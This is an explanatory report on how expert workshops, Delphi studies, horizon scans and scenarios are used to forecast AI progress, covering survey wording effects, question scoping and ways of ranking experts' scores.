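# Expert Workshops, Horizon Scanning and Scenarios for Forecasting AI

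## What expert workshops, horizon scans and scenarios can tell us about AI

Governments, research institutes and forecasting groups combine expert workshops, horizon scans and scenarios to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. In a workshop, experts in different parts of the subject, such as machine-learning researchers, economists and civil servants, estimate or describe what may happen. Horizon scanning means systematically collecting and ranking early signs of developments that may matter later, such as a new kind of model or a change in the supply of chips. Scenarios are coherent descriptions of possible futures.

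In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of the available methods, Avin (2024) argues that none of them can reliably predict the future of AI. He considers them useful because they widen the range of futures that people consider and give people with different training a common language for discussing them. Organisations that pay for such work often want something narrower, usually a date or a story they can plan around. Much of the difficulty in the field comes from turning many people's judgements into a single date or story.

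### Forecasts, scenarios and baselines

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or of the range in which a quantity will fall, by a stated date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, report a prominent example. AI researchers who answered a survey in 2023 put the chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, at 50 percent by 2047. (Language models drafted most of the review and the RAND researchers checked and revised it, so it is best read as a secondary account of other people's work.)

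A scenario can help planners even without a probability. The RAND review describes one in which AI progress stalls because of a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or new regulation. Debate about human-level AI then recedes, and ordinary questions of innovation policy take its place. Sarma and colleagues call the conditions for such a stall plausible but do not estimate their probability. Planners can still ask which current spending would prove unwise if progress stalled. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, instead describes progress towards AI systems that automate AI research.

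Scenario planners have long argued that forecasts fail when they are needed most. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) argues that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, and do reasonably well until the world changes in some major way. This criticism applies more to extrapolated trends than to probability forecasts, which can allow for a break in the trend. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts much as defence planners use scenarios, to prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. This works well enough for deciding which contingencies to think about, but a ministry that can fund only two preparations out of ten still needs some view of likelihood, even an implicit one.

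The word "baseline" causes more confusion than either of these terms. A baseline is the shared starting picture of the future that an organisation tests its plans against, and people use the word for three different things.

- A pooled forecast, which combines many people's forecasts into one by a stated rule. The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes such figures, and in early 2026 its users' combined forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most work) stood at about 2033, under the platform's own definition.
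- A set of contrasting scenarios, such as those that the UK Government Office for Science and the OECD have published for AI.
- A single story, told from the present to some end point.

Suppose a health ministry must decide how many radiologists to train for the late 2030s. A pooled forecast gives it a date for an AI milestone, and perhaps a range around that date, but doesn't describe what happens in hospitals along the way. A set of scenarios lets the ministry test a training plan against several futures, though it may not know how seriously to take each one. A single story gives staff a vivid example to work through, but they may forget that its writers chose one path among many.

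### Distributions, medians and modes

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can divide 100 percent of the probability among the possible dates, which produces a probability distribution. The table shows an invented distribution for the year in which AI reaches some milestone, as a forecaster might state it in late 2026.

| Period of arrival | Probability | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
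| Before 2030 | 12% | about 4% |
| 2030–2034 | 28% | 5.6% |
| 2035–2039 | 15% | 3% |
| 2040–2049 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 2050–2099 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 10% | – |

The median is the date with half the probability on either side. Adding from the top gives 12 percent before 2030, 40 percent before 2035 and 55 percent before 2040, so the running total passes 50 percent about two-thirds of the way through 2035–2039, in 2038. The mode is the single most likely value. Here it falls somewhere in 2030–2034, where each year carries the most probability. (The row for 2050–2099 has a fairly large total only because it covers fifty years.)

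One newspaper could report this forecast as "early 2030s", the most likely period (the mode), and another as "2038", the median, and both would be right. This gap is typical of AI timelines because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, which pulls the median later than the mode. Forecasters seldom quote an average date because the milestone may never arrive, and that outcome has no year to include in the average.

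A median also doesn't show how uncertain a person is. Two people may both give 2038, but if one is nearly certain of it and the other would not be surprised by 2030 or 2080, they would give the ministry very different advice.

### Why the exercises rely on judgement

Some aspects of AI follow measurable trends. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Over five years, the low rate compounds to about a thousandfold and the high rate to almost eight thousandfold, so even a regular trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, have also climbed quickly. On one broad exam, they rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024.

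Extrapolation can work very well when it uses a measure of what people care about. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recall in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Chess has an accepted rating scale for both humans and machines, but there is no such scale for the effect of AI on a health service. A model's accuracy on X-ray images does not determine whether hospitals will buy it, who will be liable for its errors or whether a government will restrict it.

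History is of limited help because the comparable cases are few and conflicting. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, according to studies that Sarma and colleagues cite, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Earlier AI booms were also far smaller. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s wave, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge named Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. In 2025, four large technology firms planned to spend more than $300 billion in one year. Forecasters have to use their judgment to decide which precedent is relevant, because data alone can't settle the question.

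*The Delphi Method*, a RAND study of group opinion (Dalkey, 1969), contains a useful scale for placing material from workshops, horizon scans and scenarios. The scale runs from knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, to speculation, which has little or none. Dalkey calls the broad area between them opinion, where there is some basis for belief but not enough for confidence. He observes that analysts like to work only with knowledge and leave the rest to the "judgment" or "wisdom" of whoever reads the study. He proposes instead to treat opinion openly and find good procedures for it. He places long-range forecasting in the area of opinion at best.

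Dalkey's case for asking a group rests on simple arithmetic. If five equally qualified experts name 2030, 2034, 2040, 2050 and 2090, their median is 2040. If the true answer is 2035, the median is five years off, and only one expert is closer. If it is 2025, earlier than anyone said, the median is still at least as close as three of the five. Someone who cannot tell which expert knows most therefore has good reason to prefer the median to the answer of an expert picked at random.

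The argument is weaker than it may look. The median in the second case was wrong by fifteen years, and a larger group with the same misconception would have done no better. Avin points out that every estimate in an expert survey could be flawed in the same way, so he treats surveys as evidence of what experts currently believe. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted on how to forecast AI found statistical methods more promising on the whole, with judgement as a valuable supplement. That seems right for questions about capability in the next year or two, but too many parts of the ministry's question about radiologists have no trend line.

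### Questions that can soon be checked, and questions that cannot

The question "What will be the best score on this benchmark on 31 December next year?" has an answer on a known date. A forecaster who answers a hundred such questions has a record that other people can test for calibration. If she is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events to which she gave a 70 percent chance should have happened. Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with strong calibration on questions whose outcomes are settled.

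Feedback on a forecast about 2050 arrives too late to help anyone who has to act on the forecast, and no forecaster yet has a track record on the arrival of AGI. Incentives are weaker too, because money bet on 2050 in a prediction market stays locked up for decades, so few people trade and a rich participant can move the price. Discussion does not reliably make up for these problems. In one forecasting tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records on shorter-term questions) still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured argument.

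Forecasters who do well on short-range questions may also do well on long-range ones, but nobody has shown this for events without precedent. Long-range answers have also been unstable. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2022 gave 2060 for the milestone that the 2023 survey put at 2047. Some older studies, using limited data, also found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. A long-range date is therefore better evidence of current opinion than of what will happen in that decade. The reasons behind the date may be more useful, since some of them imply nearer events that a forecaster can check.

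### Origins at RAND

Two of the main methods, Delphi and scenario planning, go back to Cold War research. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again over several rounds. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces it to experiments by logicians and mathematicians at RAND in the early 1950s. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey dates the key addition, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, to 1953. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method publicly a decade later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, giving its aim as the most reliable consensus of a group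 of experts. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a RAND publication, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The origin of scenario planning is less clear. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, credits the RAND strategist Herman Kahn with refining it after the Second World War, while *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* reports that it is usually attributed to Kahn and Wiener's work at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded after leaving RAND. Planners at Shell then developed the approach for business.

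### Who commissions the work, and for what decisions

The UK Government Office for Science does foresight work for ministers, and the OECD does it for its member governments. Research institutes often start exercises themselves, as RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology did with the 2026 review, which it paid for from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asks a standing panel of experts questions about AI over time.

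Some decisions have to be made earlier than others. Sarma and colleagues would base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, since a dangerous capability may matter before many people have access to it. They would base workforce policy on observed effects such as lost jobs, and would continue investment in innovation whatever the forecasts. They also want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider a plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

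A probability alone is of little use for such decisions. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still does not know whether she could change that chance. To find out, she needs a conditional forecast, which assumes that some other event or policy comes about. Wording also matters. In policy games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

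### The order of work

A full exercise has eight steps, which the health ministry's case can illustrate.

1. Scope: the team names the decision, the planning horizon (how far ahead to look) and the questions, with a written rule for settling each. "Will AI replace radiologists?" might become a question about the share of scans that hospitals report without a radiologist in 2038.
2. Scan: the team gathers early signals, such as trial results and changes in licensing, along with forecasts that other groups have already made.
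3. Elicit: experts give estimates and reasons through a structured procedure such as Delphi.
4. Pool: the team combines the estimates by a rule it has stated beforehand, often the median.
5. Build scenarios: participants take the factors that matter most and whose course is least known, perhaps liability law and patients' trust, and describe futures in which these turn out differently.
6. Attach probabilities: forecasters estimate how likely the scenarios or the events in them are. Some teams leave this step out on purpose.
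7. Write up: the team reports the results with the disagreements and the assumptions behind them.
8. Check: someone scores the forecasts as they resolve and revises the rest.

Few exercises include all eight, and teams often scan and elicit at the same time. People also drop out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to their Delphi on research priorities. Fifteen took part and 12 finished the second round, so the final ratings came from just over a third of those invited.

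The last step can come sooner than planned. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year because AI capabilities had advanced too fast for its yearly schedule.

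## Deciding what to forecast and how far ahead

Scoping turns a sponsor's concern into questions that experts can answer and that someone can later resolve. The team has to name the decision, the horizon and the questions, separate the different things a forecast could be about, define its terms, and state what it assumes will stay the same. Mistakes in scoping are hard to fix later because nobody knows how the experts would have answered a better question. How to make forecasts guide action was one of the most important topics identified in the Delphi that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran on research priorities.

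### The decision and the horizon

Suppose a labour ministry hears in late 2026 that "AI will transform office work by 2030". The ministry pays for clerical training courses and must decide in spring 2027 how many places to offer from 2028. If it would fund the same number whatever the experts said, it does not need a forecast for that decision, and the team running the workshop might ask about the content of the courses instead. The team can easily check this beforehand by showing officials two or three invented answers and asking what they would do with each.

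How far ahead to forecast depends on how long the decision's effects last. People who start a course in 2028 will look for work around 2030 and may hope to stay in that work for decades. The ministry therefore needs a forecast for a near date, such as the end of 2029, to set its budget, and one for a later date, perhaps 2040, to advise trainees.

The choice of horizon also changes how a result looks, which is a good reason to ask about two dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Given the same forecast, a sponsor looking to 2030 would treat that milestone as unlikely, while one looking to 2050 would plan for it. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect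 AGI within one to four years. If they are right, the conditions assumed in a plan that runs to 2040 will have changed long before then.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

"When will AI do office work?" could refer to at least three events, which Sarma and colleagues separate as follows.

- Capability: an AI system that can do the work exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
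- Deployment: companies and public bodies build that ability into widely used products or routines.
- Societal transformation: AI begins to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

AI researchers usually forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists usually forecast how it will transform the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The economic effects could come long after the capability, as they did with electricity, but Sarma and colleagues warn that very capable AI systems might shorten the delay by helping with their own deployment.

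Capability can be hard to check, though it sounds like the easiest of the three. Outsiders may not learn what a company has built, and tests of narrow tasks reveal little about how a system copes with real work. Some policymakers prefer to watch an input, such as the computing power used in training, because it is easier to measure. Sarma and colleagues consider this a crude substitute because the same amount of computing can produce models of different ability, and developers can stay just under a threshold.

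The term AGI covers several of these targets. OpenAI's founding charter defines it as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but doesn't specify which work counts or how much is "most". Another definition, of "transformative AI", requires a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. A third approach scores models on ten areas of human cognition, and gave GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Two experts who agree about everything else will give different dates if one uses the charter's definition and the other is thinking of the Industrial Revolution.

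### How definitions and wording move the date

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its results show how large this effect can be. In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. Both groups had to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

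In 2023, the median forecast for when machines could do every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. The second date should not be later than the first, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

AI Impacts has since updated those figures in its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The researchers answered the survey in December 2024, but it came out in September 2026, so even the newer figures were almost two years old when published. About 10 percent of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

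| Year of answers | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for tasks moved 19 years closer. In every round, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answer by more than half a century. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and question format may explain part of it. Perhaps people think of nurses and plumbers when asked about "every occupation", but of what they see models do on a screen when asked about "every task".

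The questionnaire told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap should not be read as the delay between capability and deployment. The summary of the RAND review reads it that way when it says that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The review's methods chapter also describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human. That wording comes from a 2012 survey by Müller and Bostrom and is a much lower standard. The researchers who checked the machine-drafted text may have missed these mistakes, but anyone who plans to use a survey figure should read the original question first.

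Smaller changes matter as well. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 50 percent and others for the chance by a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates, and Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at ten to 15 years for the same milestone. Grace, in *FAQ*, an account of the survey's methods, describes four wordings of a question on whether AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. In 2023, three had a median of 5 percent and one had 10 percent. The higher figure came from the wording that specified a loss of human control over AI. Extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction by any route, so the respondents as a group were inconsistent. (In the 2024 answers, the median for the general wording had also reached 10 percent.)

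The threshold in a definition can also change the forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, avoided the term AGI and asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do AI could take over. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do half of those tasks within 10 years, 90 percent within 25 years and 99 percent within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent doubled the forecast time. The question was clearer than most, but nobody has a full list of paid tasks to count, so the median forecast that AI could do 60 percent of them by 2028 will be almost impossible to score.

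One response to such effects is to merge the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines answers to the 2023 questions about tasks and occupations, and estimates a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. It recommends giving two such points instead of a median year. This conveys the uncertainty better, but the merged range hides how much of it comes from the wording. A ministry would learn more from seeing both sets of answers side by side.

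### Reducing 25 factors to nine

Even with clear definitions, a team will have more candidate topics than it can handle. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors that might shape the course of AI and used two tests to narrow them to nine.

The first test was decision relevance. CFG asked whether a change in the factor would alter major choices, such as where billions in AI investment go or what an international agreement contains. All 25 factors passed, so this test did its work in drawing up the long list. The second was causal independence, meaning that each remaining factor should add something that the others did not already determine. CFG removed causes that lay too far "upstream", such as a public backlash, and effects that lay too far "downstream", such as job losses. (Its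 published tables account for only 22 of the 25.)

Each factor then received a yes-or-no definition. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, even if nobody uses them for it. "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement" means that at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, establish a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above a certain threshold.

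A lawyer could settle the second of these by reading the agreement. The threefold speed-up is much harder to judge, because someone has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. CFG's charts use the score on a benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks as a proxy. Models may do well on those tasks while other parts of the research process, such as waiting for computing time, still slow the research down.

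The independence test suits CFG's purpose of combining factors into contrasting scenarios, because a factor that follows from the others would not add a new scenario. But the test would serve the labour ministry badly, because it can exclude the effects the ministry wants to know about. Two of the factors CFG dropped were "Quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion people using AI each week, and "Job loss", defined as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI. A team that builds scenarios and also asks for forecasts probably needs two lists, one of causes to build the scenarios from and one of outcomes to ask about.

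### One claim, three questions

The claim that AI will transform office work by 2030 leaves much unspecified, including the country, the jobs, the size of the change and whether "by 2030" means by the start or the end of that year. To make the claim usable, the ministry's team can write one question for each of the three stages and add resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The thresholds and results below are invented.

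| Question | What settles it | Result | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability: can an AI system on sale on 31 December 2029 complete at least 80% of a fixed set of 200 clerical tasks without human help? | A test that the ministry commissions, with office managers judging the work against written standards | 86% | Yes |
| Deployment: in the last quarter of 2029, do at least 50% of employers with ten or more office staff use AI to complete some clerical process from start to finish? | The national statistics office's business survey, first published figure | 31% | No |
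| Transformation: in the last quarter of 2029, is the clerical share of all employment at least 20% lower than in the last quarter of 2026? | The national labour force survey, first published figure | 7% lower | No |

Someone who had predicted the transformation of office work could cite the first row, and a sceptic could cite the third. Using both results, the ministry might keep most of its course places for now but teach trainees to supervise AI systems. A single yes or no to the original claim would not have given it enough information to choose that plan.

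The phrase "on sale" in the criteria excludes systems that a company keeps to itself, so the question may resolve some time after the capability first exists. The team specifies the first published figure because statistics offices revise their data. It should also write down what happens if a survey ends or changes its definition of clerical work. For example, a named expert could pick the closest substitute, or the question could become void.

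The third question does not mention AI. CFG's definition of job loss counts only unemployment caused by AI, and economists could argue about the cause for years after the figures appear. Using the clerical share of all employment removes most of the effect of a general recession and gives an answer within months. However, offshoring could produce a "yes" even if AI had little effect. The team can deal with this by asking experts for their reasons along with their numbers.

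Real exercises involve the same trade-off between precision and relevance. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents in spring 2026 estimated when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The question is precise because METR's measurements will settle it, but it covers only software, so a labour ministry cannot assume that invoices and appointment letters will follow the same schedule. METR also added a new model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so people who answered in April had less information than later respondents.

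Narrow criteria can also bias the forecast date. A forecasting platform has to reduce "AGI" to a few verifiable achievements, which are easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from expert surveys with wider definitions.

### What to hold constant

Every long-range question assumes that some things do not change. The AI Impacts surveys ask respondents to suppose that scientific work continues without major disruption, so a researcher who expects a large war to stop progress has to leave the war out of the forecast. The resulting dates are conditional forecasts, although newspapers usually print them without the condition.

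Policy responses are the hardest case when deciding what to forecast. In a study published in June 2026, 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel put 18 of them above 10 percent, where many risk frameworks would require action. When the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, only five stayed above 10 percent. Readers could therefore reach different conclusions about the other 13 risks, depending on which assumption the headline uses.

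There is a good argument for leaving policy out of a forecast. A government that commissions a forecast wants to know what happens if it does nothing, and a forecast that already assumes a response cannot help the government choose one. Leaving policy out also avoids a circular problem, since a warning may prompt action that makes it false. But governments and companies will respond to serious harm in some way, so a forecast without any response describes a world that probably won't occur, and nobody can score it afterwards. CFG included policy, making an international agreement one of its nine factors.

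The most practical solution seems to be holding only the sponsor's own decision constant and letting everyone else react. The labour ministry could ask experts to forecast clerical employment in 2029 assuming its courses stay as they are, while leaving them free to expect new laws or union agreements. If one law matters a great deal, the team can ask the question twice, with and without it, though it can check only the forecast whose condition comes true.

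### Signs of a badly scoped exercise

A poorly scoped question often produces what looks like disagreement among forecasters. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll in which 103 AI researchers all received the same definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22 percent said that it already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five. Forecasters who disagree about whether an event has already happened need a better test for it before anyone asks them when it will happen.

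Definitions joined by "or" cause a less obvious version of this problem. The study of 24 risks defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One expert may have had a pandemic in mind and another an expensive cyberattack, and both could have answered "15 percent". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* handles another vague term in the same study better. It splits "responsibility" for a risk into the obligation to lead on it, the skills and resources to address it, and the extent to which an actor causes it.

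Teams can also misstate their own definitions and questions. CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but describes the same factor as a lead of at least one year when explaining which combinations of factors it rejected. A more consequential error came up in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel's members had estimated what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, and the report at first presented it as the probability of that scenario. But if every member is sure that 23 percent of their colleagues will choose "rapid", they may all give it almost no chance of being the most common answer. The institute corrected the text after readers complained.

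Readers can catch such errors only if they can see the questions. The panel's full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), devotes an appendix of more than 30 pages to its questions. A team can catch many problems itself by giving two colleagues its draft questions and five or six invented outcomes, then asking each to decide the answers separately. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work. Some disagreement will remain even with careful definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

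## Collecting signals and existing forecasts before the workshop

Once the questions are written, the team gathers material for the experts. It runs a horizon scan to find early signs of developments that the questions may have missed, and it collects published forecasts, mostly from aggregators, which are platforms, panels or dashboards that gather many signals or forecasts in one place. In a comparison of methods in the Journal of Futures Studies, Simbarashe Nhokovedzo recommends running a scan before or alongside a Delphi study. A scan takes from a few minutes to a few months, whereas most Delphi studies take two to six months.

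### How a scan works

Much of the published detail on horizon scanning comes from conservation biology. Researchers in that field have run a global scan every year since 2010, according to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*.

Each participant begins by submitting a few candidate developments. In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, 18 experts submitted up to five each after consulting colleagues, social media, news, podcasts, official reports and recent papers. Many more people may contribute than sit on the panel. For *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, at least 369 people helped 20 core participants produce a list of 81 issues, each described in about 200 words.

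The organisers then merge duplicates and bring the candidates to a similar level of detail, because broad ones have an unfair advantage in scoring. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* gives the example of "regulation of bioengineering", which covers many narrower issues and so typically scores higher than any one of them. A labour ministry would have the same problem if it listed "AI agents" beside "software that matches invoices to orders".

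Merging takes judgement, and the result affects the scores. For their June 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues used an existing classification that sorts most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups. They acknowledge that two of the groups, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either. Both groups were rated among the five most severe, and an expert worried mainly about bioweapons may have raised both ratings. One safeguard is to show participants the merged list before they score it. In their Delphi, Gruetzemacher and colleagues sent the summarised answers back for comment before the rating round.

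Participants next score the candidates privately. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, each person had about three weeks to give every issue a single score from 0 to 1,000 combining plausibility, novelty and impact, without using any score twice. A score of 300 could mean an important development that everybody knows about, or an obscure one that will probably come to nothing, so participants also said whether they had heard of each issue before. Participants in *A horizon scan of future threats and opportunities for pollinators and pollination* did the same.

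A ministry may care a lot about developments that are already well known, so it would probably do better to score novelty, likelihood and impact separately. But with 100 candidates, each person would have to give 300 scores, and people score carelessly when they get tired. A team could use a single score to shorten the list and ask for all three only on the shortlist.

Participants discuss the highest-ranked candidates, then score them again in private. This lets them change their minds when they hear a good reason without having to do so in front of colleagues.

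### A scan of AI in conservation

Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, used this procedure to find promising uses of AI in conservation. Their panel of 27, formed in July 2024, had 18 conservation scientists and nine computer scientists and AI specialists. The panellists submitted 104 ideas and gave each a score from 1 to 1,000 that combined its potential impact with its likelihood of being realised. The organisers gave each panellist the ideas in one of three orders so that fatigue would not always affect the same ideas.

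The organisers took the 30 ideas with the best median ranks and combined similar ones, leaving 28. Twenty-five panellists attended the workshop, about half of them online, and discussed each idea for ten minutes. They then scored the ideas again. The organisers merged two more ideas and kept the top 21, because two ideas tied for twentieth place.

Some online participants missed part of the workshop and scored only some of the ideas. Reynolds and colleagues multiplied these people's ranks by the total number of ideas divided by one more than the number they had scored. For someone who scored ten of the 28 ideas, the factor is 28/11, or about 2.5, so her favourite counts as rank 2.5 and her least favourite as about 25.5. This is sensible if her ten ideas are typical, because the best of ten ideas drawn at random would on average rank about 2.6 among all 28. But the sessions covered different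 topics, and if she attended one with unusually strong ideas, the formula ranks some of them too low.

The panel did not score novelty, so the 21 ideas are better read as promising applications than as early signals. Scans on other subjects can also turn up signals about AI. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues (2026) reduced 96 issues to 35 for discussion and then to 15. Their results include low-power optical AI chips and very small machine-learning models, which could transform wildlife monitoring. These might also interest a labour ministry, because small offices could perhaps run such models cheaply on their own equipment.

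### Turning scores into ranks

Suppose four people score five candidates for the labour ministry's workshop. The table gives their invented scores, with each person's ranking in brackets, where 1 is the highest priority.

| Candidate | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average score | Median rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents process invoices without review | 300 (1) | 260 (2) | 340 (1) | 400 (4) | 325 | 1.5 |
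| Insurers stop covering AI errors | 280 (2) | 300 (1) | 300 (2) | 500 (2) | 345 | 2 |
| Capable models run on ordinary office computers | 240 (3) | 220 (3) | 260 (3) | 450 (3) | 292.5 | 3 |
| A clerical union negotiates limits on AI | 200 (4) | 180 (4) | 200 (4) | 950 (1) | 382.5 | 4 |
| Courts accept minutes drafted by AI | 150 (5) | 140 (5) | 120 (5) | 350 (5) | 190 | 5 |

With four scorers, the median rank lies halfway between the two middle ranks. The invoice agents have ranks 1, 1, 2 and 4, so their median is 1.5.

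The union agreement has the highest average score, although three of the four people ranked it fourth. This is because Dev's scores run from 350 to 950, while nobody else's span more than 220 points, so his preferences count for more in the average. He also gives every candidate a higher score than anyone else does, but that alone would not distort the result, since adding 200 points to every score he gives would leave the order of the averages unchanged. Using ranks removes the effect of his wider range because each person can rank only one candidate first.

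Other scans have used different corrections. The 2014 conservation scan averaged the ranks. Here, that would put the insurers first, with an average rank of 1.75, and leave the union agreement fourth, with 3.25. The bioengineering scan used z-scores, calculated by subtracting a person's average score from each of their scores and dividing by the spread (the standard deviation). That method would put Dev's favourite third, just ahead of the office computers.

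The median gives the least weight to a lone dissenter, who in a scan may be the only person who has noticed something. Dev, for example, might have seen a draft of the union agreement, but if the organisers cut the list by median rank before anyone talks, he may never get to say so. They could let each participant bring one candidate to the discussion regardless of its rank, which would add at most four items here.

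### AI tools for scanning

Reading takes up much of the time in a scan. Staff who copy and paste results by hand also leave a poor record of how they searched, and *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (2025) warns that this makes a scan hard to reproduce. Software can cover more text more systematically, but people still have to choose the keywords and filter the results. Experts can draw on information that is not yet online and recognise issues that have no established keyword, as the South African scan points out.

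The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a joint paper with the OECD, reports how 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries use AI. About two-thirds were already using it in mid-2025, and 60 percent of those users applied it to horizon scanning. They most valued the time it saved, though one respondent put the gain at only 10 to 15 percent and said the output needs careful analysis. Fifty-three percent of public-sector respondents said they had the relevant skills, compared with 93 percent in the private sector.

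The most common complaint in the World Economic Forum survey was that AI output is unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Respondents also said that AI tools struggle to pick up low-probability signals because they draw on existing knowledge, and that their reliance on English-language, Western and historical data narrows the results. These are serious weaknesses in a tool for finding what others have missed. However, the complaints are practitioners' impressions of the tools they had in mid-2025, and the organisers recruited respondents through professional foresight networks, where AI use may be unusually high.

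In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can find weak signals. They took 25 AI topics well established by 2024 and searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for ideas that were then rare but growing. For large language models, one such idea was the "retrieval-augmented" model, which looks up documents before answering. Two researchers checked 125 candidates and kept 66 as weak signals. Seven AI systems then had to identify these signals using only evidence from before 2024.

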